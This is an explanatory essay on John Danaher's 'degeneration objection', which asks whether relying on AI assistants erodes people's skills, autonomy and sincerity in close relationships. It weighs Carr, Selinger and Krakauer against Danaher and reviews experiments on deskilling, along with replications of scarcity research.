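# The degeneration objection: do AI assistants atrophy human cognition?

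## What is the degeneration objection, and how does Danaher answer it?

The degeneration objection holds that people who hand their thinking over to AI assistants gradually lose the ability to think well for themselves. The philosopher John Danaher named the objection in *Toward an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), where he assessed it alongside two related objections about autonomy and personal relationships. He treated the technology writer Nicholas Carr as its main defender. Danaher accepted that people's abilities probably do decline, but denied that this is a general reason to avoid assistants.

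The assistants Danaher had in mind were Siri, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana, which handled searches, appointments and messages. But he defined an AI assistant much more broadly, as any software that a person can give a target, such as finding the best restaurant nearby, and that chooses among options to meet it. This definition covers present-day chatbots as well as the phone assistants of 2018. He wrote only about personal decisions, such as which film to watch, what to cook or how to file one's taxes. He set aside government, military and commercial uses, which raise problems of bias, accountability and fair procedure that other writers had already covered at length. This restriction matters later because in private life a lost skill mostly harms the user.

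Danaher calls handing a mental task to software "algorithmic outsourcing", but he thinks outsourcing is only part of what happens. An assistant is a cognitive artifact, meaning a tool, object or process that helps with a mental task, as a map or an abacus does. Following Donald Norman, who studied how people use such tools, he looks at artifacts on two levels: how well the person and tool perform together, which usually improves, and what the person does, which changes. Someone doing sums with pen and paper does better than they would without them, but instead of keeping track of the numbers in their head, they write digits on a page and apply a routine to what they see.

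A person's cognitive ecology is the whole set of tools, habits and surroundings in which they think, and a change in one part of it changes the others. This matters for the degeneration objection because we can't tell from someone's better results with an assistant whether they have kept the skill, or from the loss of a skill whether they are worse off.

Danaher doesn't dismiss the degeneration objection by comparing it to Socrates' complaint about writing, as defenders of new technology often do. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that writing will weaken memory and make readers seem wise when they aren't. The defenders argue that this complaint sounds quaint now, and that complaints about AI eventually will too. But AI assistants may not change our cognitive ecology in the same way writing did, so Danaher thinks the critics' particular claims still need an answer. Socrates also sounds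 quaint only because we know how writing turned out, and nobody yet knows how assistants will. One could add that history hasn't shown Socrates to be wrong about memory. He may have been right that readers remember less and wrong only in thinking that this loss outweighs the benefits of writing, which is very close to Danaher's conclusion about AI.

### From Whitehead to Carr

Carr's argument, in *The Glass Cage* (2014), starts from an opponent. In 1911 the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote that civilisation advances as people become able to do more things without thinking about them. He compared thought to cavalry charges: an army has only a few, they need fresh horses, and a general should save them for the decisive moments. Danaher turns this into a case for AI assistants:

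1. Mental labour is difficult and finite, so time spent thinking about trivial matters limits our ability to think about important ones.
2. It is good to have the time and ability to think the more important thoughts.
3. So it would be good to spend less mental labour on trivial matters and more on important ones.
4. AI assistants reduce the mental labour that people spend on trivial matters.
5. So it would be good to outsource more mental operations to AI assistants.

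Danaher doesn't present this argument as formally valid, and its weak step is the one from 3 and 4 to 5. In an earlier post on Carr for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he identified two assumptions behind that step. The first is that people will use the labour they save for something important, when they might just move on to other trivia. The second is that machines will stick to trivial matters and leave the higher kinds of thinking to us. This second assumption is much less plausible for software that can write an essay than it was for Siri, and Danaher doesn't discuss it in the 2018 paper.

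Carr attacks the same step by disputing Whitehead's assumption that saved mental capacity remains available for later use. He thinks people who stop exerting themselves on small problems lose the faculties they would need for large ones, and with them both the satisfaction of deep thought and its usefulness in solving life's problems.

The psychological support for this is the generation effect, reported by Slamecka and Graf in 1978, which is that people remember better what they work out for themselves. The IEET post illustrates it with word pairs. One group memorises HOT: COLD and TALL: SHORT, while another gets HOT: C___ and TALL: S___ and has to fill in the missing words first. The second group remembers more later. Subsequent studies found a similar benefit for understanding concepts and solving problems. Carr argues that if mental work builds memory and understanding, removing the work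 should reduce them. He cites puzzle experiments by Christof van Nimwegen in which on-screen help seemed to have this effect.

The generation effect supports this reversal only loosely. Experiments on word pairs compare people who learn something well with people who learn it less well, so they suggest that an assistant could keep someone from acquiring an ability. They don't show whether a person who already has the ability loses it through disuse. Danaher doesn't challenge the reversal on this point because he has another reason to accept some decline. The brain is plastic, and when people stop performing a task, other tasks can take over the resources it used.

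### What Carr would have to show

Danaher grants the decline but denies that it matters much by itself, and he offers his own experience with budgeting as evidence. He finds budgeting mind-numbing and had failed at it several times before his bank began to sort his spending into categories, chart it and suggest savings. He stopped keeping a daily mental tally, so he has presumably lost some ability, but he now saves more each month.

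This is an easy case, because the man had repeatedly failed at budgeting and so had little ability to lose. The bank's charts also made him more aware of his spending than before. But the example does show that decline at one task needn't be a loss overall. Danaher says that to make a general objection, Carr must show either that the decline is non-local, spreading from the task handed over to other tasks or to thinking at large, or that it destroys an ability of such high intrinsic value that life without it would be much worse. The wider ecology might also make things worse than the assistant would alone, and Carr has tried to argue this from research on distraction and multitasking.

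Danaher seems to misremember his own treatment of the claim that decline spreads. When he first discusses it, he says that it makes Carr's argument more interesting and more challenging, and he gives three replies meant to hold even if the claim is true. They concern how much the spread would matter, what might offset it, and what a careful person could do about it, and none disputes that it happens. Yet two sections later he writes as if he had shown that Carr could not establish any pervasive effect.

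### Value, and the risk of losing the assistant

Danaher's main reply is that thinking has two kinds of value, and it can have one without the other. It is intrinsically valuable when working something out is rewarding in itself, and instrumentally valuable when it gets us things like money, shelter and status. If a task matters only for its results and the person doing it never enjoyed it, there is little to regret in handing it to an assistant that gets results at least as good.

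The only instrumental danger Danaher accepts is decoupling, which means losing access to the assistant because the user is cut off or the network of devices breaks down. People could prepare for this by keeping up their own skills. He says that whether this is worth the effort depends on how likely decoupling is and how severe its effects would be, and that total disconnection is rare today. Drawing on the philosopher Richard Heersmink, he adds that a world full of such devices may reward people who use them expertly, so someone who gives them up to stay mentally sharp could lose more than they gain.

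Danaher names two quantities, likelihood and severity, but argues only about likelihood. Severity can make even an unlikely problem worth preparing for. For example, it is a good idea for hillwalkers to be able to read a map, even though few of them lose the use of their phone on a mountain.

Danaher advises people to be discerning about using assistants for tasks they value in themselves. He wants to go on reading philosophy and thinking critically about it, for example, and he admits that the new ecology might make that harder. So before adopting an assistant, people should consider what kind of task it takes over, what decline is likely and what they would gain. Which tasks count as valuable in themselves is partly for the individual to decide and partly a matter of social norms.

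But assistants may change both. A philosophy column in Prospect warns that a world dominated by AI tempts people to value intelligence only as a means to an end, apart from what learning does for character. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, describes how this could happen. On Ferdman's account, people come to value a capacity by practising it for a long time, usually with others who already value it. Someone who has only practised it shallowly never learns what mastery is worth, and so sees little reason to protect it. If enough people are in that position, the social norm weakens too. Ferdman also thinks it unrealistic to expect individuals to resist by willpower when their surroundings keep encouraging them to offload.

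This argument is about how skill develops, and it includes no data on how many users it describes. It probably applies most strongly to young people. Danaher's advice works well enough for an adult who already loves reading philosophy, because he knows what he would be giving up, but a fifteen-year-old who has never written an essay unaided would struggle to apply it.

Ferdman agrees that losing a particular skill, such as basket-weaving or even coding, can be harmless, but thinks a decline in core capacities always matters. These are the capacities to know, create, form relationships and exert one's will, and they are natural candidates for the very valuable abilities in Danaher's test. Carr would still need evidence that everyday use of an assistant damages them.

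### The scarcity reply and its evidence

Danaher's remaining reply concerns people who are short of money, food or time. It draws on the scarcity theory of Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir, who hold that people fix their attention on whatever they lack and have less mental capacity left for everything else. Danaher reports deficits of up to 15 IQ points among people short of income, along with weaker self-control. He argues that an assistant could free some of their mental capacity by taking over part of this load. He cites no experiment in which an assistant did this, and the scarcity findings he relies on have not held up well.

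One of Danaher's sources is a 2012 paper by Anuj Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir. In its first experiment, fewer than sixty people played a word-guessing game with either few guesses ("poor") or many ("rich"), then took a test of cognitive control. The poor players did worse, averaging 45 against 53. *An exercise in self-replication* (Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir, 2019) reran the experiment and analysed 997 people. This time the poor players did slightly better, averaging 44 against 42. Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir suggest that the rich players may have tired themselves out because they had more guesses to make. Nine of the thirteen analyses in the 2012 paper did replicate, including the main ones on over-borrowing, but the one on mental fatigue, which Danaher's argument depends on, did not.

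The results on attention have also been disputed. In a shooting game from the same paper, poor players had three shots per level and rich players had fifteen. The poor players scored more per shot, which the original paper attributed to greater focus. *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* (tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan, 2026) re-analysed the results and found a different explanation. Later shots on a level earn less for everyone because fewer targets remain, and in the large replication the two groups did equally well on their first three shots. Poor players borrowed more because they ran out of shots, and so had to choose whether to borrow, on 45% of levels, compared with 2% for rich players. When they had that choice, poor players borrowed 69% of the time, while rich players always borrowed.

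In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 scarcity studies online and got significant results in four, mostly on financial and consumer decisions. They found that scarcity had minimal influence on cognitive ability. In a correction (2022), they withdrew one of the 20 attempts over mismatched materials and noted that two of the original findings had been null.

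The claim about IQ goes back to a 2013 study of poverty by Mani and colleagues. In one part, described by the Mind and Behaviour Research Group at Oxford, researchers gave shoppers in a New Jersey mall hypothetical money problems, such as a car repair. In another, they tested Indian sugarcane farmers before and after harvest. Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance*, pooled 26 effects from experiments and natural experiments on money and mental performance, with about 30,000 participants. They could not tell whether an effect exists. Their best estimate was 0.06 standard deviations, with a plausible range from zero to 0.18. Since a standard deviation is 15 IQ points, that is roughly one point, or three at the top of the range. The conversion is crude because the studies used many different tests, but both figures are far below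 15 points.

Money worries may still impair reasoning in some places. In *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making*, an experiment in rural China, prompting people to think about urgent money problems lowered their accuracy on a reasoning test from 61.5% to 54.6% in Yunnan but made no meaningful difference in Shaanxi.

A weaker version of Danaher's reply still holds. As tho Pesch and colleagues point out, a diner on a tight budget, unlike a rich one, has to add up the bill before ordering. Poverty requires such extra calculations whether or not it impairs thinking, and an assistant can do them. But this is a practical benefit of the kind Danaher's main reply already covers. It gives no independent reason to think that assistants restore the mental capacity Carr fears they erode.

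### Two rules

Danaher gives his advice twice, and the versions differ. At the end of the section on degeneration, he says it is probably best to avoid an assistant if the task is intrinsically valuable, *and* the decline is likely to be widespread, *and* the instrumental benefits are slight. In other cases, he says, people can overstate the harm. In the paper's conclusion, he says people should probably keep up their own ability at a task if its value is mainly intrinsic *and/or* they run a high risk of losing the assistant. If the value is mainly instrumental and they are unlikely to lose the assistant, there may be no problem.

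So the case for avoiding an assistant requires three conditions together, while the case for keeping up a skill requires only one of two. People can also keep up a skill without avoiding the assistant, for example by using it during the week and practising without it on Sundays.

Using the budgeting app is acceptable under both rules. Danaher doesn't value budgeting for its own sake, it is a small part of his life, and the app benefits him financially. Nobody else relies on him to budget, and the bank seems unlikely to withdraw the service. If the bank announced that it would close the service next year, decoupling would be nearly certain, and by the upkeep rule Danaher should start learning to budget. The avoidance rule still wouldn't apply. He counts a need for resilience when judging whether a decline is damagingly widespread, but that would satisfy at most one of the three conditions.

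The rules differ more clearly on moral advice. Danaher mostly leaves moral advice aside, though he says that some of his remarks on degeneration carry over. *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to enhance the human intellect, describes a man called Theodore who always has a moral adviser available on his phone and accepts all its advice without hesitation. Any decline in his moral reasoning will be widespread, because moral choices turn up everywhere, and most people would call moral reasoning valuable in itself. But if the advice is good, the benefits are large, because Theodore treats people better than he otherwise would, so the avoidance rule does not apply to him. The upkeep rule does, even though he will never lose his phone. *AI as IA* favours something close to upkeep and points to tools that leave the reasoning to the user, such as one that warns of an ethically risky physiological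 state or tracks progress towards charitable goals.

It is fairest to read the rules as a pair, under which users keep up the ability in a wide range of cases and give up the assistant in a narrow one. Theodore may then keep his adviser, provided he argues with it. But the rules leave a gap. Whether a decline spreads to other abilities plays no part in the upkeep rule, and it matters under the avoidance rule only for tasks that are valuable in themselves. Writing letters of complaint might fall into the gap if nobody enjoys it, an assistant is always available, and giving it up also weakens a person's ability to build an argument. Neither rule would apply, even though Danaher said Carr had to show a spreading decline. Danaher could fix this by applying both rules to every ability the decline is likely to reach, not just to the task itself. But users would then need to know how far a decline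 spreads, and most of them have no way of finding out.

### Is decoupling the only practical danger?

Danaher writes that decoupling and breakdown are the only problem from an instrumental point of view. That would be true if assistants either worked or visibly stopped, but they also make mistakes while still connected, and the user needs enough skill to notice. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that deskilling is an overlooked AI risk, describes research in which the critical thinking of people using generative AI shifted towards writing prompts, checking facts and fitting the answer to its purpose. This is the changed task Norman describes, and it includes checking. Ferdman cites research in which professionals' dependence on AI eroded their ability to assess its output. Danaher's argument doesn't cover people at work, but there is no obvious reason for private life to be different.

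Suppose an assistant makes an error in 5 out of 100 tasks. A user who has kept the skill catches four of the five errors, while a user who has lost it catches only one. The average harm per task from losing the skill is the assistant's error rate, times the fall in the share of errors caught, times the harm each error does. This harm occurs even if the user never loses access to the assistant.

Danaher might count an undetected error as a breakdown, but then breakdowns would no longer be rare, and the upkeep rule would cover far more of life than he suggests. A better reply would be that checking is often easier than doing. He can see his savings rise without being good at bookkeeping. He could also point out that before he had the app, he budgeted badly and caught none of his mistakes. An assistant that makes a few errors he misses can still do better than that, and losing a skill matters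 less as assistants improve.

These answers work for tasks whose results are quick and easy to see. They help little when someone learns three years later that their software misfiled a tax return, and even less in the case of Theodore, whose best means of recognising bad moral advice is the judgement he has stopped using. For tasks like these, a reliable connection isn't enough to make the skill dispensable, even if its value is purely instrumental. The upkeep rule should also require people to keep up an ability when they would have no other way of noticing the assistant's mistakes.

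## Does relying on an assistant also cost autonomy and sincerity?

Danaher thinks the general objection fails because it treats any decline as bad. He finds two narrower objections more plausible. One is that assistants erode autonomy, a person's ability to run their life by their own values. The other is that they spoil certain exchanges between people who are close. The second objection may also meet the test he set Carr, because it points to an ability that may be so valuable that losing it would make life much worse.

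### The abacus and the calculator

David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, links lost ability to lost autonomy in his *Nautilus* essay *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016). He divides cognitive artifacts into complementary and competitive ones. Complementary artifacts train their users, so someone who practises long enough on an abacus can put it away and calculate on an imagined one. Competitive artifacts, such as calculators and satellite navigation, do the work for the user, and people who lose them are no better at the task than when they started. Krakauer counts machine learning systems as competitive. He is less afraid of a hostile superintelligence than of apps that take over small decisions, such as what to order from a menu, until people stop exploring their options and exercising judgement.

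Being "no better than when we started" is strictly a failure to learn rather than a decline, though Krakauer also thinks competitive artifacts threaten abilities that people already have. In a second post for the IEET, Danaher objected that Krakauer's distinction is too simple. A notepad and pen greatly improve his thinking, but they neither replace it nor train him to do without them. A chatbot is even harder to classify, because one student can have it explain long division until they no longer need it, while another has it do the sums. So the distinction probably applies better to ways of using a tool than to tools.

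### Raz's three conditions

An assistant can weaken the link between what a person decides and what happens. If a robot vacuums the house, its owner can take credit only for buying and using it. Danaher finds this acceptable in many cases, since it saves effort for things that matter more. He is more concerned that an assistant can shape a person's choices by selecting what they see. To assess this, he uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an autonomous choice needs a rationale the chooser can understand, an adequate range of valuable options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

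Many AI systems are opaque, so users may not understand why a system recommends one thing over another. Danaher thinks this opacity only partly undermines the rationale condition. Someone who gets several recommendations still has to weigh them, and even someone who follows a single recommendation can understand their own reasons for deferring. He sees a serious problem only if deference becomes completely automatic.

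That may happen more easily than he expected. In experiments by Shaw and Nave, faulty AI answers made people's reasoning less accurate, while using the AI made them more confident, even after errors. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback didn't eliminate the pattern. These results suggest that people often skip the reflection Danaher relies on, though accepting wrong answers in an experiment isn't the same as a settled habit of deference.

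A reason to defer to an assistant in general may also be a poor reason to defer to it on a particular occasion. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) point out that most AI systems give no warning when they are likely to fail, whereas radiologists learn the known faults of an MRI scanner. A user can therefore know that an assistant is usually right and still not know whether to question it this time.

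Danaher thinks assistants may help with the options condition. There are far more books, films and songs than anyone can consider, and too much choice may leave people unable to decide or full of regret, though he admits the evidence for this is mixed. An assistant can shorten the list. He also expects it to learn what people like and so bring their choices into line with their higher-order preferences (their preferences about what to want).

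Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, give a reason to doubt this last point. Recommendation systems typically learn from behaviour such as clicks, which shows what people want now rather than what they wish they wanted. Someone trying to give up gaming may therefore keep seeing the latest games. Users can correct this only if they notice the problem and the system lets them.

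Someone choosing from a short list may also not know what was left off it. In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Expand the Human Mind?*, the researcher Giuseppe Riva warns that agents will shape how people experience the outside world. Riva and his colleagues call AI "System 0" because it acts before quick intuition and slow reasoning, which psychologists call System 1 and System 2. In *Before You Think*, Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) defend this account over Shaw and Nave's, which treats AI as a third system that supplements or replaces the other two. If they are right, careful thought at the moment of choice isn't enough, because a diner can think hard about three restaurants without learning that there was a fourth.

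### Hypernudging

Danaher considers independence the most challenging of Raz's conditions. He doesn't expect much outright coercion, which requires a threat to make someone worse off. A health app that threatened users with higher insurance premiums would be coercive, but people would probably notice. Nudging is harder to detect. A canteen nudges its customers when it puts the healthy food at eye level, leaving every other choice open. The regulatory theorist Karen Yeung uses the word "hypernudging" for nudging by software that learns from a person's past behaviour and constantly rearranges their options to make the designer's preferred choice more likely.

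Danaher replies that nobody's preferences are entirely of their own making and that no way of presenting options is neutral. He thinks hypernudging differs from ordinary nudging only in degree, mostly by being more personal, but he accepts that the law may have to stop third parties from hijacking it. Laitinen and Sahlgren agree that the difference is one of degree, but add that nudges can undermine autonomy when people can't see how they work. The difference can still matter a great deal, because a hypernudge can be tailored to each person and timed for when they are most tired, unlike the layout of a canteen's shelves.

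Danaher also concedes that a few companies with their own agendas control much of the technology. He replies that churches and states have long had similar power, and that a small number of well-known companies is easier to hold to account, as the Cambridge Analytica scandal over voter data showed. People can also choose smaller assistants. But the long history of such influence doesn't show that it is harmless, and companies can be held to account only after someone has exposed the abuse.

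Koessler (2024) argues that conflicts of interest between companies and users grow as assistants take on more tasks with more leeway, and wants regulators to draw on fiduciary law, which governs people who act or advise on someone else's behalf. Benn and Lazar, in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, think the objection to manipulation is weaker against individual interactions than against the whole structure of automated influence, which an individual user can do little about.

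Danaher says nobody else can tell us whether a choice has made us happy, so we should trust our own judgement and stop using an assistant that serves us badly. But this safeguard is weaker if the assistant changes the values we judge by. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and others in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased one way or the other. Their posts tended to follow the model's bias, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted that view. Buijsman and colleagues infer that such shifts could build up over years of use. The experiment doesn't show that, but it does show that people can miss an influence they would need to notice before they could reject it.

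On autonomy, Danaher advises avoiding an assistant if the options are few enough to manage alone and its maker's motives or centralised power are abhorrent. If the options are overwhelming but the maker is still objectionable, users have to weigh their need for help against their objections. He also warns against thinking of ourselves as helpless. His advice is reasonable for companies that people already distrust, but it offers little protection against unnoticed influence from a company they like.

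### Is a lost skill lost autonomy?

Even an honest assistant might reduce autonomy if its users lost the ability to do things themselves. Laitinen and Sahlgren distinguish the exercise of autonomy from the capacity for it. Deciding to delegate a task can be an autonomous act, especially when it frees time for something more meaningful. But if people delegate too much, they may lose some of the capacity to direct their own lives.

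Buijsman and colleagues consider autonomy one domain at a time. They count competence as part of autonomy, so a programmer who can no longer write code unaided has lost some autonomy in programming. They think this need not be a problem if the programmer and the assistant together produce better code than the programmer once did alone. They worry much more about losing the ability to make decisions or to control one's own values. They also warn that people who lose skill may lose confidence in their unaided judgement, and so stop overruling the assistant when they should.

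In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) also treat thinking for oneself as a matter of degree. They count working things out and trusting others for good reason as features of it, and a person can do more or less of each. A person could therefore work out less for themselves and remain fairly autonomous, as long as they still had good reason to trust others.

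Losing a skill seems to threaten autonomy mainly when people need that skill to decide which tasks to delegate and when to take them back. Danaher's bank can do his sums and leave him to decide what he is saving for. If he could no longer tell whether its suggestions suited his plans, he would have lost some control of his life, however much money he saved. People use this judgement in many tasks, so losing it would be closer to the non-local decline that Danaher said Carr had to show.

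### Affection on a schedule

The philosopher Evan Selinger objects to automation in close relationships. Selinger (2014), *The Outsourced Lover*, criticizes Romantimatic, an app that reminded people to text their partners and supplied messages such as "I love you" and "I miss you". Another app, BroApp, automated messages to girlfriends so that men could spend more time with their friends, although it may have been a joke. Carr made a similar complaint in Rough Type's *Terms of endearment, computer-generated*, which mocked Google's messaging app Allo for suggesting "aww cute!" as a reply to a photo of a friend's pet.

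These apps now look primitive, but the practice has spread. Scientific American reports a survey by Match and researchers at the Kinsey Institute in which 26% of single Americans said they used AI to enhance their dating. That was a 333% rise in a year, which implies about 6% the year before.

Selinger argues that apps like BroApp are deceptive because they treat sincerity as an obstacle even though partners have committed to it. Danaher rejects this as a general argument. He says white lies can sometimes help a relationship, and an automated message needn't be a lie. He imagines asking Siri on Monday to send his partner affectionate messages at three random times that week. He means what they say, so he isn't necessarily deceiving her.

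The random times make this example less innocent, because their most obvious purpose is to make the messages seem spontaneous. If his partner gets one on Thursday afternoon and concludes that he was thinking of her then, she may be wrong. Danaher is right that automation doesn't make a message insincere, and there would be no deception if she knew about the arrangement. But if she doesn't know, even a true message can mislead her about how and when it came to be sent.

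Selinger also argues that an affectionate message is sometimes valuable because the sender is thinking of you at that moment and chooses to tell you so. An automated message can have the same words and effect without that thought or choice. The Dish's *Clicking Our Way To Cliché* (2015) reprinted a passage in which Selinger made the same complaint about predictive text, which he thought would lead us to give others "more algorithm and less of ourselves".

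Danaher takes this objection much more seriously. He calls it as close to an in-principle objection as we are likely to get, but only for acts whose main value lies in doing them consciously at the time. Splitting a restaurant bill and texting that you have arrived safely aren't such acts, because all that matters is the right sum or the news. Saying "I love you" can be either kind of act. Its value may lie in the immediate response when a partner has just said it face to face, and at other times in its sincerity or its effect. For mixed cases, Danaher recommends doing the thing yourself at least some of the time. His general rule for relationships is to avoid assistants where they replace the conscious engagement that gives an act its value, and otherwise to use them if they don't mislead anyone.

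Carr could cite the ability to attend to someone and respond in person as the highly valued ability in Danaher's test. Danaher says Carr's worries are strongest here, since people need to keep this ability in order to use it when it matters. In the IEET post, he extends the point to virtues such as generosity and courage, which may also lose their value if a machine performs them for us.

But Selinger's argument shows that the ability is valuable, not that it declines. If a man automates an anniversary message, it loses its value immediately, even if he can still write one perfectly well. The degeneration objection requires the further claim that, after automating enough messages, he will struggle to write one himself.

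### Habits and machines

People also do many things without conscious thought and without any machine. An experienced driver, for example, hardly thinks about movements that a learner has to concentrate on. Danaher calls the resulting puzzle the paradox of internal automaticity. If a man says "I love you" back by reflex, he seems no more present than if an app had replied for him. Carr discusses habits of this kind sympathetically and sees no threat in them. Danaher thinks critics who accept automatic habits but reject automatic devices should explain why.

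Danaher considers three replies critics could make to the paradox. First, they could accept that thoughtless habits are just as bad wherever conscious participation matters, and object to assistants only when they encourage thoughtlessness. Second, they could say that people control their own habits, whereas companies may control people's devices. Danaher doubts this, because culture also instils habits that serve other people's interests, such as automatic deference to social superiors. Third, they could give habits the benefit of the doubt because habits have deeper biological and cultural roots, but he thinks this won't satisfy anyone who wants an explicit justification. He concludes that the paradox weakens the objections without defeating them.

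Bauer and Dubljević (2019), in *AI Assistants and the Paradox of Internal Automaticity*, deny that internal and external automaticity are equivalent. They argue that a large degree of internal automaticity is essential to our sense of autonomy and therefore ethically good, while the external kind is not. Danaher found no justification for favouring habits, and this argument offers one. But it doesn't justify every habit. Laitinen and Sahlgren treat the sense of autonomy as fallible and distinct from autonomy itself, and someone who defers to their superiors by reflex may still feel free.

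The reply most weakens Danaher's treatment of automatic deference. He conceded that such deference would seriously threaten rational choice, but used the paradox to soften the concession. If habits and devices aren't equivalent, the paradox gives no reason to soften it. His other conclusions about Raz's conditions don't depend on the paradox, so the reply doesn't affect them. The reply also does little to support Selinger's argument about presence. However important habits are to autonomy, a man who says "I love you" by reflex still has his mind elsewhere, and Selinger can object to that too.

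The paradox has even less force against the degeneration objection, which is about lost ability rather than absent attention. An experienced driver who changes gear without thinking is still practicing, and can pay attention to it again on an icy road. Someone who lets a machine drive gets no practice. Carr can therefore accept habits and still fear automation.

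## Do people get worse at the tasks they hand over?

Danaher granted that people probably do get worse at the tasks they give to an assistant. Experiments can now test this, but the results are easy to misread, because someone may do badly without an assistant for any of three reasons. They may have lost a skill, which is called deskilling. They may never have acquired the skill, because the assistant did the work they would have learned from. Or they may just be missing a useful tool, with their own abilities unchanged, like someone trying to read without their glasses.

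Each explanation calls for a different comparison. If researchers only compare how people perform with the assistant and without it, a drop may reflect nothing more than the missing tool. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) argues that to show a change in the person, researchers need to compare them with similar people who have a different history of using AI. If everyone started as a beginner, a worse result among the AI users means that they learned less. Only deskilling is degeneration in the strict sense, and to show it, researchers also need to know that people could do the task beforehand.

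### The greyed-out arrows

Carr's experimental evidence comes from Christof van Nimwegen. *The Over-Assisting Interface* (2004), by van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Schijf, describes an experiment in which thirty people solved a computer puzzle nine times. They had to move coloured balls between boxes, using a dish that held at most three, without letting blue balls outnumber yellow ones in a mixed group. For fifteen people, the screen greyed out the arrows for any illegal move. For the other fifteen, every arrow worked, but the program undid illegal moves and showed an error message.

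After about four rounds everyone solved the puzzle quickly, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in time or number of steps. But in a test afterwards, all fifteen people without the greyed-out arrows identified the key rule about blue and yellow balls, compared with 60% of those who had them. The assisted players were nearly as good at judging particular moves, scoring 5.8 out of 7 against 6.2, so they could play well without being able to identify the rule. A companion paper, *Externalization vs. Internalization*, reports that after a ten-minute distraction the assisted players ran into an average of 7.7 dead ends, against 1.5 for the unassisted players, although the overall difference between the groups fell just short of significance.

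The 2004 papers don't support Danaher's statement, in his summary of this research, that the assisted group was faster at first. Van Nimwegen and Burgos, in *Performance in a planning task*, remark that people with the greyed-out arrows didn't do better at any stage. The closest thing to an early advantage is in their own experiment, which used a different task. In it, 43 people scheduled speakers for a conference, and some of them saw the available slots light up. Those people made their first move after about 15 seconds rather than 20, but they took just as long overall and made more unnecessary moves. The slots lit up throughout, so the experiment can't show whether people got worse at working without help.

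Eight months after the puzzle experiment, fourteen of the thirty participants came back, seven from each group. Those who had learned without the greyed-out arrows took an average of 432 seconds to solve the puzzle again, compared with 778 for the others. The gap is large, but the groups were very small, and the difference is significant only on a one-tailed test (t = 1.81, with 12 degrees of freedom), which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The gap disappeared after people had solved the puzzle once. The unassisted learners also did better on a closely related puzzle about missionaries and cannibals, solving it an average of 4.1 times, compared with 1.4 for the others. That difference is significant on both one-tailed and two-tailed tests.

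None of the participants knew the puzzle beforehand, so they had no skill at it to lose. Either the assisted group learned less, or what it learned lasted less well. A missing tool might also explain part of the delay; van Nimwegen and colleagues don't say whether the assisted group got its greyed-out arrows back at the retest. Calling the other group unassisted is also a little misleading, because error messages told them when they had broken a rule. The experiment compares software that prevents mistakes with software that points them out afterwards.

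### Pupils and programmers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly a thousand high-school pupils as they practised mathematics. Some classes used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their textbooks and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving version raised them by 127%. When the pupils then took an exam without help, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while those who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as the textbook group. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where some of the researchers work, reports that pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned.

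The textbook group sat the same exam without a chatbot, so the comparison is better than a before-and-after. But that group had also practised without a chatbot, while the others had to change how they worked at short notice. The exam came only minutes after the practice and used problems that matched the practice ones, so it shows very little about what pupils would remember a month later.

The exam result is also less certain than first reported. Pupils in the same class share a teacher, so their results aren't independent, and the study had only 44 classes. When Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data with methods suited to so few classes, the probability of seeing an exam gap this large by chance rose from about 2% to about 11%. Their best estimate is still a loss of about five percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a loss of twelve to a gain of one or two. The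 exam difference between the ordinary chatbot and the tutor was no longer statistically significant either. The gains during practice held up, so the best-supported finding is that the tutor greatly improved practice scores but did not detectably improve exam scores.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a clearer loss among adults. In the study, 52 people with experience in the programming language Python had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with a code library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. People who had the assistant averaged 50% and people who didn't averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The assistant didn't make its users significantly faster.

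The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. If so, the explanation is much the same as for the puzzle, where players who could make illegal moves found out why those moves were illegal. But this is again a failure to learn. The participants knew nothing about the library when they started, and the experiment gives no reason to think they left knowing less Python.

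### Students who learned more with a chatbot

AI that doesn't withhold answers can also leave students no worse off. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use any AI tool they liked and had an ordinary ChatGPT account open. On a test without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Students with AI access broke the rules more often on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

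The students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, which may explain why they did better than Shen and Tamkin's programmers. The AI had mostly spared them drafting, and their test was on the subject, whereas the programmers were quizzed on what the assistant had been doing for them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a week later the AI group also wrote slightly clearer and more relevant essays without AI, despite having had less practice writing them.

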